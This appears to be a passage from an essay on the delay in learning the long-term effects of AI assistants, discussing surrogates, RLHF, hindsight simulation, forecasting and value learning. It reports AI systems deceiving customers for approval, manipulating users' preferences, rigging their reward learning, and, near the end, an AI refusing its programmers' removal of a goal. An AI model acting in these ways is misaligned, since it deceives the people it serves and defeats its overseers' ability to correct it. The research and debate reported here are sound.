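Those experiments are also a selected group, because companies usually stop an experiment early if the change is obviously bad. As a result, they know less about how the effects of harmful changes develop. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce. The platforms' experiments typically last from three days to three months, and even Facebook's two years is short compared with the 13 to 39 years that the social policy trials took to produce their late results.

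### Assistants that learn from approval

Developers already train AI assistants on a surrogate that is available almost immediately. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people pick which of two answers they prefer, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Preference meets Prentice's condition only if answers that people like equally well also benefit them equally in the long run. A flattering answer and an honest one can easily be equally popular but have very different effects on someone who acts on them.

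Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer on any given evening, and a rater would probably like it. Repeated over several weeks, it can keep the user from facing the truth. Ratings of individual answers would miss this harm because each answer contributes only a little to it.

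In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute had 2,302 British adults talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Most were randomly assigned to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group to discuss hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's.

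Several measures that developers might use as surrogates would have made the advice look more beneficial. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, and they gave ratings about one point higher, on a five-point scale, when asked whether it had made them feel better. But the same was true of people in the control group who followed suggestions about their hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives are more likely both to take advice and to feel better. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues also found that people were more likely to follow advice from a more flattering model.

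Mood right after the conversation would also have been a poor measure of long-term effects. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse at first than those who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. An assistant that learned from immediate mood would learn to steer people away from discussing their problems.

AI advice may still be useful despite the trial's results. The trial tested one conversation with a model that is now old, and relied on people's own reports of what they had done. Three weeks is also too soon to judge career advice. The estimated difference in well-being at follow-up was −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04, so there could be a small effect in either direction.

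### Proposals for slower signals

Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being, and that users can choose to switch on. They describe three kinds of training signal, at very different costs. The cheapest scores each answer for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to see another person's side. A more expensive signal comes from a model that predicts, partway through a conversation, how it will eventually turn out, much as RUDDER's network predicts a final return. The most expensive comes from following people up and favouring the conversations that they regret least. (Asking people to judge simulated consequences is a further option, which depends on having a good model of the world.)

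The easily collected signals have the same weakness as other surrogates. Anderson and colleagues say that researchers would have to validate the scored features against outcomes that matter, and a model can learn to predict how conversations turn out only from conversations whose results someone has collected. The follow-ups they propose would come days or weeks later, which would reveal advice that people soon regret but miss most of what happens over ten years.

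*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study of such follow-ups. It used a browser extension that asked people to rate an AI's answer straight away and again after a related event, such as the arrival of a booking confirmation for someone who had asked for travel ideas. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave 71 follow-up ratings. When their trust in an answer changed, it usually fell, often because they had checked the answer in the meantime. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the study shows that developers can collect follow-up ratings without much trouble.

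Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, propose that a system learn most of its behaviour from plentiful short-term feedback and use scarce long-term feedback only to choose among a few variations. In their numerical example, a policy has 50 adjustable settings. If the system can set 49 of them correctly using short-term feedback, it needs about 98 percent less long-term data than if it had to learn all 50 from long-term feedback.

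This is probably the most practical of these ideas. An assistant could learn grammar, facts and manners from quick ratings, and use long-term results only to learn how often to contradict people. But learning that one setting would still take 160,000 people per group and ten years. The approach also depends on the best long-term behaviour being close to what short-term feedback teaches. If years of approval had made an assistant flattering in many small ways, changing how often it contradicts people would not undo the flattery.

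Denton and colleagues recount how recommendation platforms moved from optimising for clicks to optimising for "long-term value", which they mostly measured by whether people kept coming back. Return visits are a slower surrogate than clicks, but they don't measure well-being either, because people also come back to things they are addicted to.

### Validating a surrogate for good values

Developers can sometimes reject a surrogate early. If six-month measures fail to predict how people are doing after two years, developers have little reason to trust them for ten. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence for a surrogate than failing is against it. Facebook's weaker quality ranking, for example, looked good after a month, so anyone evaluating it then would have approved it.

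Confirming a surrogate requires observing the long-term outcome. The experts at the workshop broadly agreed that a company can't validate a surrogate index without running at least some long experiments. The same must hold for a surrogate for good values, if good values are the ones whose long-term effects are good. Other evidence, such as knowing how a surrogate leads to the outcome, can make it more plausible, but doctors also had a plausible explanation for using extra heartbeats as a surrogate, and it misled them.

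A supporter of surrogates can reply that the developers need to wait only once. They could start 50 ten-year experiments this year, each testing a different change to the assistant and each large enough to detect an effect of 0.01 standard deviations. That would take 16 million users, which is feasible for an assistant with 100 million. By 2036 the developers would know which early measures had predicted the late results, and could use those measures to judge every later change within months. Sigerson and colleagues say a company needs at least as many long experiments as its index has components, so 50 would support a fairly rich index. These experiments would form a much larger version of Athey and colleagues' "library", and would be well worth having.

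Its results would apply most safely to changes like the ones tested. The experts generally agreed that a surrogate works well only among experiments of the same kind, so one learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading about changes to ranking. They added that surrogates go out of date as the experiments evolve.

A surrogate is more likely to fail when a system is trained on it than when it is used to test changes. A company that tests a few dozen changes picks the one that scores best, while a learning system searches for anything that raises the score, including things no past experiment tried. One expert gave the example of a company that finds that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then sends everybody a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before. Likewise, an assistant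 that learned to maximise evenings with friends might nag its users into seeing people they don't much like. The weight of 0.3 points per evening may not apply to those evenings, because it came from people who chose whom to see.

The developers could check whether the surrogate still worked by always keeping some users in long experiments and refitting the index whenever new results came in. But they would not find out until 2046 whether the surrogate they were training on in 2036 still worked at the time.

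## Predicting consequences instead of waiting for them

If the assistant's developers could predict how contradicting users more would affect those users, they would not have to wait ten years to find out. Hibbard thought an intelligent machine would make such predictions itself, using a *world model*, a learned model that predicts an action's consequences. This is the strongest reply to the problem of delay. People often rely on similar predictions, for example when they insure a house without ever having lost one in a fire.

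### Hibbard's simulation argument

In his December 2002 message to Yudkowsky, Hibbard added that planning would emerge from a simulation good enough to solve credit assignment. The following May, a correspondent worried that machines built to make people happy might drug them. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) replied that brain chemicals bring short-term but not long-term happiness, and that an intelligent AI would learn the difference. Two weeks later, Yudkowsky raised a similar objection, among others, to reinforcement. Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would come to associate happiness with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and addiction.

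The argument has four steps:

1. The machine learns from experience how the world changes and how actions affect it.
2. Before acting, it runs this model forward for each possible action, far enough to include the late effects.
3. It compares the predicted futures. The difference between them is its estimate of the action's causal effect.
4. It immediately reinforces the action with the better predicted future.

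Besides avoiding the delay, a machine with an accurate model can run both futures with the same chance events, which removes the noise that hides small effects. It can also change only the action, which removes confounding.

The rest depends on the first step, which the drugs example makes look easier than it is. A machine could learn that addictive drugs make people unhappy in the long run because many people have taken them and others have recorded what happened. The harm is also large and often visible within months. No such record exists for a new drug or a new kind of assistant. Predictions of long-term effects can also be wrong. Doctors expected hormones to protect women's hearts, but the Women's Health Initiative trial contradicted them.

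Hibbard thought engineers could control the accuracy of a machine's world model through the quality and quantity of the machine's brain power. More brain power would help a machine learn more from the evidence it has. But unless the machine can infer long-term effects from short-term ones, someone still has to test its model on long-term effects.

Sometimes that inference works very well. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead using laws they have tested over much shorter periods, but they know those laws very precisely, and little from outside disturbs the planets. It is unclear how precisely a machine would have to understand people's lives to make similar long-term predictions about them.

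### How small errors grow

Reinforcement learning has a partial answer in the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It limits how wrong a predicted return can be if the model is slightly wrong about each step. Let p be the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place at each step. For example, if the model gives a user a 30 percent chance of a good day tomorrow and the true chance is 31 percent, p is 0.01. Suppose also that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the model gets the rewards themselves right. Then

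error in the return ≤ γp/(1 − γ)²

The possible error grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), because each day a share p of the probability can move to the wrong states and stay there for all the remaining days. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors about rewards do less damage, because they don't change which state the simulation moves to next.

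This limit is too pessimistic for long horizons, because it lets more probability go astray than there is. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, corrected this and found the exact worst case:

error in the return ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The table uses daily steps and a model that misplaces only a thousandth of the probability each day.

| Effective horizon | Highest possible return | Original limit on the error | Exact worst case |
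|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100 days | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 days | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |
| 5,000 days | 5,000 | 24,995 | 4,167 |

The γ of 0.9998 that gives an effect ten years away about half its weight corresponds to a horizon of 5,000 days. At that horizon, the model's error can reach 83 percent of the highest possible return. Lobel and Parr prove this with a simple example in which a person stays in a good state forever, but the model includes a small daily chance of her falling permanently into a bad one. If that chance is one in a thousand, the modeled probability that she is still in the good state after ten years is less than 3 percent.

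Suppose contradicting users more changes their satisfaction by 0.002 of its range every day, as in the assistant example. The lemma guarantees that the model predicts the direction of this change correctly only if p is below about one in five million, and nobody knows human life that precisely.

Real errors are rarely this damaging. Unhappy people often recover, and a mistake that affects both simulated futures equally, such as an overly optimistic economic forecast, cancels out when the machine compares them. The lemma shows that a model can predict tomorrow almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the next decade, but it doesn't prove that long-range prediction must fail.

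*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements on this problem have to come from how the model learns, not from better mathematics. Developers could, for instance, train a model to predict the ten-year result directly instead of chaining 3,650 daily predictions. Daily errors would then not accumulate, but the first training examples would take ten years to arrive, as with RUDDER. The examples would also have to come from a similar assistant, because according to the 2022 survey, a second version of the lemma adds an error that depends on how far the new policy differs from the one that produced the data.

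### Feedback after a simulated outcome

Researchers have already trained assistants on predicted consequences, though not consequences ten years ahead. In ordinary training from human feedback, people rate an answer before they know its consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call the benefit a person expects at that point the *foresight value*. An assistant can raise it by giving the person false hopes. The *hindsight value* is the benefit a world model predicts from what the person goes on to do. False hopes don't raise it unless they lead to better decisions.

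In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, such as which television to buy. A world model then simulates how the purchase turns out, and the evaluator sees the result before choosing between two conversations. Developers can keep the conversation out of the world model's input so that the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by praising the product.

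Liang and colleagues tested this on assistants that advised customers about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping setting, each customer had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and could choose one of three products or buy nothing. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product's. A large language model served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model, and produced 10,000 training comparisons for each setting.

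| Training of a small Llama model | Customer satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Actual benefit (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Simulated outcomes from a large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Simulated outcomes from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, the assistant learned to tell customers that products met their requirements when they didn't. Using simulated outcomes largely fixed this, even when the world model was small and less accurate.

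The results held up with 200 human participants, who used a slightly newer model. Right after the conversation, they rated the two versions of the assistant almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 to the one trained on simulated outcomes. After they learned whether their purchases were suitable, the first rating fell to 2.65 while the second barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, measured by whether buyers returned the product, was 64 percent for the first version and 23 percent for the second. Training on simulated outcomes also made the model somewhat more truthful on tests unrelated to shopping.

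This is good evidence that simulated outcomes can stop an assistant from gaining reward by misleading people. But a shop is easy to simulate, because a table records whether a television has an 8K screen, and the customer's outcome follows immediately from that fact. There is no such record of what ten years of being contradicted does to someone. If the world model wrongly predicts that contradicted users become lonely, evaluators will see lonely users, and training will make the assistant more flattering.

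Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the world model's errors, since those errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the user. They are right, but the assistant can still learn to take whichever actions the model wrongly favours. Evaluators may not notice, because a simulated life can be convincing in every detail and still be wrong about what caused what. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) gives a similar warning in its title.

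Liang and colleagues also prove that evaluators' choices come closer to the ideal as they see more of the future. If evaluators see N steps, the part they haven't seen can account for a share γᴺ⁺¹ of the possible difference. With a daily γ of 0.9998, that share is 99.4 percent after thirty days of hindsight and 48 percent after ten years. This result assumes that the simulated years are accurate, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a model may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

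### Forecasts that can be checked within weeks

The accuracy a world model could reach is partly an empirical question, and AI has improved quickly at answering short-range forecasting questions. ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

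Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are competing against human forecasts made in 2024 and not updated since. The institute had acknowledged this and planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall. A system can enter the main ranking 50 days after submitting its forecasts, so whoever is ahead, these results provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for the 2030s.

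*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could keep working sensibly over longer periods. It replayed real news, market prices and social media posts from 2026, showing agents only what had appeared by each simulated moment. The eight tasks lasted from two weeks to two months. Some were routine, such as reporting prices every hour, and others required forecasts.

In one task, agents maintained probabilities for 60 questions about elections, conflicts and the economy during March 2026. Using the overall frequency of "yes" as the forecast for every question would score 0, and perfect foresight would score 100. GPT-5.6 terra had the best average, 34, and four of the eight models scored below zero in every set-up. Terra fell to −5 in a set-up that activated agents on a schedule. Agents revised their forecasts most often in this set-up and kept moving them closer to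 0% or 100%, often towards the wrong answer. Jin and colleagues left out the most powerful models because of their cost, so today's best systems would probably do better.

Two of the tasks also let agents learn from their results, which they got within about a day, but they learned unevenly. In one task, agents predicted which Reddit posts would attract at least 50 comments within a day. Daily notes on their past predictions and the outcomes raised the average score in five of six set-ups but lowered it from 43 to 37 in the sixth. In the other task, agents had to anticipate sudden moves in prediction markets, and notes helped less consistently. Some agents chose a poor routine at the start and kept it for weeks. One that checked Reddit every twelve hours scored 5.5, while runs of the same model that checked every six hours scored 38. Running three copies of an agent and following whichever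 had done best so far improved the Reddit scores in all six set-ups.

The replayed world also never reacts to the agents. Whatever they do, a war starts or a price falls on the recorded date. This makes scoring fair, but the agents forecast only what would happen anyway, whereas an assistant choosing between two ways of treating its users has to predict what difference its own choice will make. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays 90 days of news and inspired the forecasting task, has the same limitation.

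### Forecasts of what an action will change

*State forecasts* predict what the world will be like, while *impact forecasts* predict the difference an action will make. David Rhys Bernard, then a doctoral student, drew this distinction in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a request for research funding on Manifund. Most research has been on state forecasts.

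People have some skill at predicting the effects that social science studies find. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) collected forecasts for 100 research projects. People overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

Language models now predict study results better than simple statistical methods do. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the published plans for economics studies, nearly all of which were randomised, and asked them to predict the results. The models couldn't search the web, and Vivalt used only papers released after each model's training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was about 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the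 average effect found in the other papers. The models also estimated their uncertainty fairly well. For five of the six, the ranges meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time did so 75 to 83 percent of the time.

This is an impressive result, and it would help developers reject changes that are likely to do serious harm. But the effect in the assistant example is only 0.01 standard deviations, about a fifth of Astra's median error. If the model's errors had that median size and were equally likely in either direction, it would correctly predict whether contradiction helps or harms only about 55 percent of the time. Part of the error comes from chance variation in the studies, so the true figure could be somewhat better. Vivalt also notes that well-described studies may be the easiest to forecast.

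The studies Vivalt used had probably collected most of their data before the models' training ended, so the models were predicting a programme's effects under conditions their training data already covered. Predicting a new assistant's effects in 2036 also requires predicting how the world will change by then.

Bernard's own study came closer to this problem. More than 500 people predicted the results of seven randomised trials after five to ten years, when the only published results were from about two years in. Experienced forecasters did better than academics at judging the range of likely effects, but no better at picking the most likely one. Every group was overconfident, and neither the forecasters nor the academics consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. In a comment published by the Social Science Prediction Platform, the economist Chris Blattman reports that both the experts'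 predictions and the actual results of a ten-year follow-up of an anti-violence programme differed from what his team had expected.

### Forecasts over decades

Evidence about longer forecasts is scarce because someone has to make them and then wait for the outcomes. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reviewed past attempts and found that most could not be compared with a simple baseline, so it was hard to tell whether the forecasters had any skill. In a 2022 tournament, 169 people made forecasts about long-term risks to humanity, but *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score them only on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025.

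Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but not changes to national borders. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy also fell faster on topics where expertise hadn't helped with shorter forecasts. So long-range skill exists, but only for some questions, and the study covered slow-moving things that rarely change.

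The record in economics looks better. Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that simple statistical models were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead, meaning that outcomes fell within the predicted ranges about as often as they should. An earlier version, quoted by the blog himaginary (2026), concluded that this was possible for up to 25 years but not 50. But a forecast can be well calibrated because its range is very wide, and a range that runs from a severe slump to a long boom won't help anyone choose a policy. These economic forecasts are also state forecasts, so even an exact prediction of average life satisfaction in 2036 wouldn't show whether the assistant had raised or lowered it.

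A supporter of world models can reply that developers could test them on past events instead of waiting for new results. They could train a model only on records from before 2009, describe Tennessee's pre-kindergarten programme to it, and check whether it predicts the lower test scores that appeared years later. A model that correctly predicted this and many similar outcomes would deserve much more trust than one that had only predicted next month's news.

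The test is worth running, but it has two weaknesses. Knowledge of the results can leak into the model, and *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as one reason to doubt claims of superhuman forecasting that rest on old questions. There are also few long-run trials to test on, and none measured the effects of 100 million people consulting the same AI for ten years. Short-term predictions are easier to test, but their accuracy is only a surrogate for the long-term accuracy that matters.

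### Effects nobody can foresee

Philosophers have asked whether anyone can foresee enough of an action's consequences to judge it by them. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Much smaller acts can also have enormous effects, because a delay of a few minutes can change which child a couple conceives, and that child's life then affects many others. Lenman concludes that the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total and give us only a very weak reason to think that one action will have better consequences overall than another.

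The usual answer is that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Sparing the woman could lead to a tyrant, but it could just as easily lead to someone who stops one. Since we have no more reason to expect the first than the second, we can ignore both and decide by the effects we can foresee. Lenman rejected this answer, partly because he doubted that having no evidence entitles us to treat two possibilities as equally likely.

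Hilary Greaves argued in *Cluelessness* (2016) that unforeseeable effects can be expected to cancel out in some cases. When someone decides whether to help an old woman across the road, every story in which helping leads to disaster has an equally plausible counterpart in which not helping does. Greaves called this *simple cluelessness*. In *complex cluelessness*, people have real reasons to expect large effects in each direction and no clear way to weigh them. Distributing malaria nets saves children's lives, for example, but may also change the size of the population, which could be good or bad for later generations. The considerations on the two sides are different, so they may not balance.

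The assistant raises both problems. Contradicting one user may change whom she meets that evening, and eventually who is born. A forecaster can reasonably leave out such chance effects. Prediction has an advantage here over learning from actual results, which include them. Contradicting 100 million people is more like the malaria nets. It might make a society better at noticing its mistakes, or it might reduce people's trust in one another, and either effect could last for generations. A world model can produce a number for the net effect, but nobody has tested a model on effects like these.

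A cautious developer could give such numbers less weight the further ahead they reach. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* describes a model of this kind, in which forecasts become noisier with distance. In a simple version, where the developer assumes before seeing any forecast that effects average zero, the best estimate is

estimate = forecast × s²/(s² + n²)

How much of a predicted effect a developer should believe depends on how widely true effects usually vary and on the typical size of the forecast's error. If both are 0.05 standard deviations, the developer should expect half of the predicted effect. If the error grows to 0.5 at a longer range and the variation stays the same, the developer should expect only 1 percent of it. The calculation relies on the assumption that long-term effects average zero and usually have a certain size, and people disagree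 about that assumption in cases of complex cluelessness.

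## Why outcomes do not say what is good

Suppose the assistant's developers had a complete record, free of noise and confounding, of how every user's life would go over the next ten years, both if the assistant contradicted users more and if it did not. The record might show that more contradiction would make the average user 0.01 standard deviations more satisfied with life, rid each user of a few false beliefs and lead one user in fifty to lose a friend. The developers would still have to decide whether that is an improvement.

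If they go by satisfaction alone, the answer is yes. But they could also hold that losing friends matters more than a gain in satisfaction too small to feel. The record can't settle which view is right, because it covers what happens to people but not how much each thing matters. The same question arises in real data from Moving to Opportunity, where the mothers ended up happier but no richer.

### Values come from other values

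Hibbard argued in May 2003 that "values can only be derived from other values". He was replying to a correspondent who thought a programmer shouldn't permanently fix an AI's values. The correspondent wanted the AI to understand where values come from, so that it could work them out again as the world changed. Hibbard said this wouldn't work. An AI could learn in great detail what each set of values would lead to, but it would already need some values, which he called base values, to prefer one result to another.

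This is close to David Hume's observation that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone, but it still leaves room for a lot of learning. Hibbard's example was a baby who at first values touch, warmth, milk and smiles, and later develops a rich set of values about her mother. An AI that began by valuing simple signs of happiness could likewise come to value friendship after learning that friends make people happy. But it would value friendship only for that reason, and would have no reason to protect friendships if friends stopped making people happy.

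Hibbard favoured a clear standard. He complained that the guidelines of Yudkowsky's institute used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, and warned that powerful people would exploit the ambiguity to build AIs that served themselves. The public can at least understand and argue about a standard like human happiness.

A clear standard causes trouble if it is wrong, a possibility Yudkowsky asked about in his December 2002 reply to Hibbard. His best guess was that good consists of people getting what they want, however they choose to define it, but he said he might be wrong about that too. Suppose people want their beliefs to be true as well as pleasant. An AI that keeps them happy with flattering falsehoods will score well every year, and a longer record will only make it more confident in the flattery. Developers can learn from low scores that the AI has chosen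 bad means, but not that the standard is bad, because they use that standard to calculate the scores.

Hibbard's partial answer was to keep humans "in the loop", so that the AI's values would change as people's did. People are usually unhappy when they find out that someone has deceived them, and their unhappiness would lower the score. This would catch errors that people notice and mind, but not a deception that nobody discovers or that people have learned not to mind.

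### Dewey's view that people can test their values

The American philosopher John Dewey would have found the line between base values and other values too sharp. In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929) and *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he treated value judgements as hypotheses that people test by acting on them and living with the results. Someone who thinks a quiet life in the country would be good is partly predicting how she will find it once she is there and knows what she has to give up for it. If she is bored and lonely after a year, she has learned something about the value of quiet as well as about the countryside.

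Dewey also argued that people judge ends together with the means of reaching them, rather than fixing their ends first and looking for means afterwards. He retold Charles Lamb's comic story of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and who from then on burn down a house whenever they want some. We laugh because we weigh the pork against the loss of a house. If the pork's value were settled before anyone considered that loss, burning the houses would not be absurd.

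This is probably the best philosophical support for learning values from long-term effects, and people do find out that they wanted the wrong things. But the test depends on several assumptions. The woman must already mind being bored and lonely, or she would learn nothing from the year. She has to know that the country made her lonely, and not the divorce that led her to move there. She must also still be a good judge of her life when the year is over.

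Dewey could accept that she needs other values to judge the results, but he held that no value is permanently exempt from testing. She uses her dislike of loneliness to test her love of quiet, and in another year she might do the reverse. So Dewey and Hibbard disagree less than they seem to. Both would have people test values against other values, but Dewey denied that any value has to be the base for the rest.

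The difference matters more for a machine. A person can test one value against her others, and she also has sympathy, shame and friends who argue with her, while a machine with only one reward has nothing else to question it with. Yudkowsky made a similar argument to Hibbard. He said that human altruism came from particular pressures on our ancestors, who argued about one another's motives, and that reinforcement alone wouldn't reproduce it. Developers would have to put that moral complexity into an AI directly, he argued.

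### When actions change the judges

An AI that talks to people for ten years may also change how they judge their lives. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the mathematics of reinforcement learning to include this possibility. Standard reinforcement learning scores every action by a single rule. In the paper's model, how a person scores the AI's actions depends on her state of mind at each step, including her beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change that state.

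Their main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. After two steps the total is zero, after three it is +100, and it keeps rising. An AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it looks more than two steps ahead. The original Bob would want it never to do this, even if he later became a conspiracy theorist, but the converted Bob would want it to keep showing him the theories.

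The developers could try to avoid this by changing whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to do this and found a problem with each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI converts Bob |
| The person at the end | The AI may do anything that the final Bob will approve of |
| The person at the start | The AI keeps Bob as he was, even if he began as a conspiracy theorist |
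| The person as she would have become without the AI | The AI gives up on helping her grow wiser than that |
| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves her natural development unchanged | The AI can often do nothing useful |
| The person now, ignoring all later steps | The AI still uses tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
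| Every possible version, none of whom may end up worse off | The AI can often do nothing at all |

If a user rates her life ten years from now, the rating comes from the person she has become by then. If the assistant has flattered her for a decade, she will be used to flattery when she gives it. Carroll and colleagues think that optimizing this final rating gives an assistant even more freedom to manipulate people than optimizing the sum of their ratings along the way, because the final rating leaves out their earlier objections.

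Clickbait raises clicks today and lowers trust later, so a learner with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. But a longer horizon also gives the learner time to change people slowly and to benefit from the change. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple case with two states of mind and an irreversible change. If the learner can earn a higher average score from the changed person than from the original one, then over a long enough horizon its best policy always includes making the change. Hibbard wanted machines to give the distant future a lot of weight, but in this case doing so makes changing people worthwhile for the learner.

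Suppose the AI instead offers Bob piano lessons, which he hates at first and later loves. The scores could be exactly the same as before, but most people would want the AI to go ahead, even if they think the converted Bob obviously shouldn't count. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story like this can reverse our intuitions while the mathematics stays the same, so the numbers alone may not identify the right objective. This difficulty remains even though their analysis assumes that the AI already knows everyone's possible preferences and how they change. They are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

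### Learning processes that an AI can rig

Perhaps the AI could learn the right standard as it goes along. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies AIs that do this while acting on what they have learned so far. The paper calls such a learning process *riggable* if the AI's own actions can change, on average, which standard it ends up with.

Their example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Her mother will say banker and her father will say doctor. Success is easier for a banker, so she would score 10 by a banker's standard if she became a banker, but 1 by a doctor's standard if she became a doctor. If she wants the highest score, she will ask her mother. She won't have learned which career is right, because she determined the answer by choosing whom to ask.

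Now suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point, so that it brings 9 points instead of 10 by the banker's standard and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor's. Asking the father is better by both standards, yet the child still asks her mother, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues simulated another version, in which both parents would say doctor. The simulated child knew this, so it asked neither and went straight for the banker's money.

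The assistant could do the same with its users. If contented, undemanding people are easier to satisfy than curious and critical ones, it can raise its future scores by helping people become undemanding.

Armstrong and colleagues want a learning process to be *uninfluenceable*, which means that facts about the world determine the right standard and the AI can only discover them. In their example, an AI that has to follow the goal someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change that goal. If it has to follow whatever the envelope contains in an hour, it can write the goal itself. It also can't change the goal if it has to follow what people would have written had they never switched it on. The AI can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note isn't evidence of what people would have written.

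For the assistant, this would mean judging users' lives as they would have judged them if they had never used it. Nobody can observe those judgements, but the developers could ask people who have never used the assistant to judge the lives of those who have, which seems worth trying. However, an assistant with 100 million users also affects people who don't use it, and a panel of non-users might reject things that users were right to learn.

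Hibbard eventually found a similar flaw in his own plan. In a one-page note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he acknowledged that the AI would maximise its reinforcement by modifying people to make their long-term life satisfaction easier to achieve. He credited the general problem to Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey (the AI researcher, not the philosopher) and said that one of his newer papers replaced the idea.

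Yudkowsky had accused Hibbard of a different error. In 2003 he told Hibbard that vast numbers of tiny mannequins could satisfy a machine that valued happy faces and voices, and in *Magical Categories* he recalled his similar prediction that Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard always rejected this, arguing that a superintelligent machine could tell a person from a picture of one. He may have been right, but that doesn't fix the error he admitted in 2012, because the modified people would be real and would really be satisfied.

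Silver and Sutton's proposal has the same weakness, because user feedback adjusts the AI's reward function while the AI is operating. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that any learning process people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Critics also doubt that users would have good reward functions to choose from. Suppose their feedback sets the weights on a hundred measurements, such as heart rate and sleep. If a very capable agent would do something terrible to maximise any weighted combination of these, letting users change the weights would help little. This worry is serious for an agent that could force people to exercise, but less convincing for a weaker assistant, which would probably behave well under many of the combinations.

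### An AI that can rewrite its own goals

An AI might change itself as well as other people, which raises the question of stability. *Stability under self-modification* means that an AI able to rewrite its own code keeps the values it has. This differs from *convergence*, which means that successive corrections bring an AI's values closer to the right ones, and which long delays can prevent. An AI can be perfectly stable with terrible values, and an AI on course to converge can stop the corrections itself.

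In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky describes an AI with three goals whose programmers want to remove the third. The AI uses its current goals to compare the futures with and without the change. It refuses because, after the change, it would pursue only two of those goals instead of all three.

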